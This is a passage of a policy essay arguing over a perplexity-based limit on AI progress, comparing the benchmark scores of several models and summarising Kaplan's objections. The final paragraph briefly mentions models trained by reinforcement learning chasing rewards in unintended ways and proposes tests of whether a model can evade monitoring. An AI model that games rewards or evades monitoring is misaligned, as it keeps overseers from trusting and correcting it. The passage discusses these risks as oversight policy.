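GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal at predicting text but 22 points apart in ability. That is more than a year and a half of progress at Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three Claude models also have nearly identical perplexity but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

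Pachocki had already listed this weakness, and he proposed basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". The events of 2026 are his best answer to Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. Perplexity can fail to reflect the gains of one period and still reflect those of the next, but a company that relied on it alone wouldn't know which kind of period it was in.

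Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to the limit by manipulating the score or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its makers didn't intend. He would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He also suggests that a company wait a while before using a new model to help build its successor.
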